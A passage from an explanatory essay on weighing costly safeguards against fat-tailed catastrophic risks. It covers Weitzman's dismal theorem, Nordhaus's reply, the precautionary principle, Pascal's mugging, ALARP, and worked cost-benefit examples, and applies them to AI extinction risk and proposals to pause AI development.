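| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 million | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 8,000 | about 1.1 trillion | about 137 million |

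Worse catastrophes are less likely, but they add more to the total expected loss. An economist therefore can't stop counting at some level of severity and ignore anything worse.

Weitzman does not think that people should actually pay an infinite amount. He sets a lower limit on consumption, below which civilisation ends, and bases it on how much people would pay to avoid that. In his main example, the share of their consumption that people should give up to remove a catastrophic risk is

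*qλ* ÷ (1 + *qλ*)

where *q* is the probability of the catastrophe and *λ* is the value of civilisation per person, as a multiple of one person's consumption. If *q* is 0.5% and *λ* is 1,000, people should give up 83% of their consumption. If *λ* is 100, which is roughly how people value their own lives, the share is 33%. If it is 10,000, the share is 98%. Nobody knows which value of *λ* is right, so the calculation gives no reliable answer about how much to spend.

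The theorem is an unusually direct argument for exposure limits. Weitzman says the only legitimate way to avoid the problem is to know that something limits the total damage. If a danger can affect only a small part of what a society owns, the fatness of the tail matters much less. A cap on losses can create such a limit where there is no natural one.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, accepts that rare events can dominate a decision but thinks the theorem applies less widely than Weitzman suggests. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) shows that fat tails make rare events dominate only if the harm also grows faster than the probability shrinks.

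He illustrates this with two sets of assumptions. They imply the following changes each time the remaining consumption is ten times smaller:

| | Probability falls by a factor of | Harm grows by a factor of | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | about 320 | about 32 | finite |
| Second example | 100 | about 320 | infinite |

Both examples have fat tails, but only the second leads to the dismal result. It also assumes that people are more averse to risk.

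Nordhaus doubts that the harm can grow without limit. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay even if the probability of impact is one in 10 followed by a million zeros. But societies accept a tiny chance of disaster when preventing it would be ruinously expensive. Weitzman replies that replacing infinity with a very large number does not solve the problem, because the result still depends on a number nobody can justify.

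Nordhaus also looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. But these data are weak evidence about the far tail, because they come from countries that survived and include no collapse that ended civilisation.

His most useful point for deciding whether to build a buffer is that the theorem includes no policy choice. It concerns how bad things might get, not how much any action would help. A buffer is worth only as much as the harm it prevents, so if nobody can deflect the very largest asteroids, they are no reason to pay for a deflection system, however terrible they are.

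Nordhaus suggests a way to tell whether rare events dominate a decision. Suppose a town plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. Planners can repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then 10,000. If the best distance settles at 120 metres, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best distance, and the town needs another way to decide.

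Weitzman (2011) later replied to his critics that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about fat-tailed uncertainty than to their technical form. He and Nordhaus both want analysts to include extreme outcomes instead of cutting them off at an arbitrary point, but they disagree about whether anyone can then trust the calculation. Weitzman's view supports paying a lot to cap an open-ended loss, even without a precise estimate, while Nordhaus's supports comparing the cost of each buffer with the harm it would prevent.

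### The precautionary principle

In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Taleb, Read and colleagues propose a rule that avoids the cost-benefit calculation for a small class of dangers. It applies when an activity might cause harm that is irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread everywhere. The burden of showing that the activity is safe then falls on the people who want to go ahead. Their reason for the rule is that no later gain can make up for ruin. For all other risks, Taleb and colleagues recommend ordinary risk management.

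The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until it is proven safe leaves patients with a disease it might have cured. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. Weitzman raises the same difficulty about his own theorem, which he describes as a "generalized precautionary principle". He asks whether taking it too literally would freeze all progress, and how to compare the worst outcomes of climate change with those of remedies such as nuclear power or deliberately cooling the planet.

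Taleb and colleagues can reply that their principle does not cover deaths from lack of a medicine, because those deaths, though tragic, do not spread or threaten humanity's survival. If only one option could lead to global ruin, the principle forbids that option and allows the other. Sunstein also supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody knows, so he and Taleb disagree less than the objection suggests.

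The reply doesn't work when every option carries some risk of ruin. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence would still face existential risks from other technologies, and that superintelligence could help reduce them. If he is right, we cannot use the principle to decide whether to build it. The principle still implies that deaths from ageing, however many, are a different kind of loss from extinction.

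People also disagree about which dangers belong in the special class. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops. Weitzman considers a disaster from such crops extremely unlikely, because countless genetic combinations have already arisen in nature and only the fittest survived, so crops bred for human purposes should compete poorly in the wild. Both sides take fat tails seriously, and their disagreement is about the biology.

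### Do tiny probabilities forbid everything?

If a large enough harm justifies precaution no matter how improbable it is, someone can block any activity by imagining a terrible enough result. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed mugger threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems a reason to hand over one's wallet.

Ord and colleagues argue that the imagined dangers of dropping a pencil and of not dropping it cancel out. The argument fails if only one option has a plausible way to cause the harm. They also say their method could mislead people only if decision theory itself were flawed, but some critics would say Pascal's mugging reveals such a flaw.

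Even when the possibilities do not cancel out, a tiny probability can set a limit on what people should pay for protection without forbidding anything. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of a large asteroid impact is about one in a billion each year. If such an impact killed all 8 billion people, the risk would amount to an average of eight deaths a year. A society that spends up to $10 million to prevent one death should then spend up to $80 million a year to remove the danger. That would pay for some telescopes but not for a $10 trillion deflection system. Counting future generations would raise the limit, perhaps enormously, so the objection is hardest to answer for people who count them.

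In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price accepts that this rule might seem to prohibit almost anything, and suggests that NASA's managers had a similar worry before the Challenger disaster. When engineers warned against launching in the cold, one manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?"

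Price considers the objection reasonable but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The AI Futures Project, for example, puts the probability at 75% if development continues at full speed. With a probability that high, the argument does not depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast harm.

A sceptic can reply that these figures are guesses. Price answers that safety decisions must often rely on rough expert judgements, and that the burden of proof is unequal because people who wrongly dismiss an extinction risk may cause far more harm than people who wrongly take it seriously. This is a good reason to investigate the risk and adopt protections with small downsides, but it does not show that a buffer with large downsides is worthwhile, because wrongly delaying a useful technology can also lead to many deaths.

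Waiting for AI to meet Price's suggested safety standard could take a very long time. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth every year, it would take about 138 years to reach one in 10 million, and nearly everyone alive today would have died by then. If it halved every year, it would take 21 years. The case for such a strict standard therefore depends on how fast safety research can progress, as well as on how much future generations count.

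### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law uses a compromise between ignoring costs and weighing them equally against benefits. Whoever is responsible for a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the responsible organisation may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

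Suppose a chemical plant has a one in 1,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people. A second safety valve would cut the chance to one in 10,000, preventing an average of 0.045 deaths. If the regulator values each life at £2 million, the benefit is £90,000. A valve that costs £200,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the regulator considers costs grossly disproportionate only when they exceed three times the benefit, the plant must install the valve. It would not have to install one that cost £2 million.

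The rule therefore adds a margin to the cost-benefit calculation. A threefold margin covers moderate errors in the estimated risk, but not a model that underestimates the probability of the explosion by a factor of 1,000.

It is harder to judge whether a buffer is worth its cost when the possible harm is extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that if there were even a negligible chance of an AI model causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP helps, because it lets a developer deploy a system once the cost of further safety measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But if the harm really is infinite, then, as in the dismal theorem, no cost is disproportionate, and the developer could never stop adding safety measures.

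A finite value makes the rule workable but still very demanding. At £2 million per life, reducing the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth £16 billion, even counting only people alive today. A company might have to spend billions on safeguards that reduced the risk only slightly.

The rule can also be too lenient. It requires companies to take every reasonable measure, but sets no upper limit on the risk that remains. If developers knew of no practical way to reduce a 10% chance that their AI system would cause extinction, they could deploy it and still comply. A rule for AI would therefore also need a maximum acceptable risk, set by somebody other than the developer, because a company that accepts the remaining risk does so on behalf of everyone else.

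### A cheap buffer and a costly one

People can sometimes decide whether to buy a buffer without settling these disputes. Suppose experts think the chance that a new technology causes a disaster is between one in 10,000 and one in 10. The disaster would kill a million people, and the government values each life at $10 million, so the loss would be $10 trillion. Two buffers are available, one costing $50 million and the other $50 billion, and either would halve the chance of disaster.

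| | Cheap buffer | Costly buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit if the chance is 1 in 10,000 | $450 million | −$49.5 billion |
| Net benefit if the chance is 1 in 10 | about $500 billion | $450 billion |
| Chance at which it breaks even | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

The cheap buffer is worth buying at every probability in the experts' range, so the experts don't need to agree on one. The expensive buffer could be an excellent purchase or a very bad one depending on the probability, and nobody trusts the estimates of it.

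The costly buffer is easier to justify if the government can cancel it early. Suppose it costs $10 billion a year for five years, and research in the first year will show whether the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 or one in 10. If the government must commit to all five years at the start, the buffer is worthwhile only when the one-in-10 figure has at least about a 10% chance of being right. If it can cancel after a year, a 2% chance is enough, because a false alarm wastes $10 billion instead of $50 billion.

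A buffer can also create new dangers. Suppose the costly buffer drives the technology to countries with weaker safeguards, and this adds a 0.5% chance of an equally bad disaster. The buffer then breaks even only if the original chance of disaster is at least one in 50. If the move abroad adds a 5% chance instead, the buffer is not worth having anywhere in the range, even if it is free.

Cutting off an AI's internet access during tests is a buffer with fairly small drawbacks, and a developer can restore access later. A long international ban on advanced AI could have much larger drawbacks. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could push research into secret or military programmes, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more.

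Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are. Failing to pause could also cause irreversible harm, since people can still build superintelligence after a delay but may be unable to undo a catastrophe. However, the deaths that occur during a delay are also irreversible.

Bostrom finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up, which makes it unlikely to become permanent. But it would probably last only a few months.
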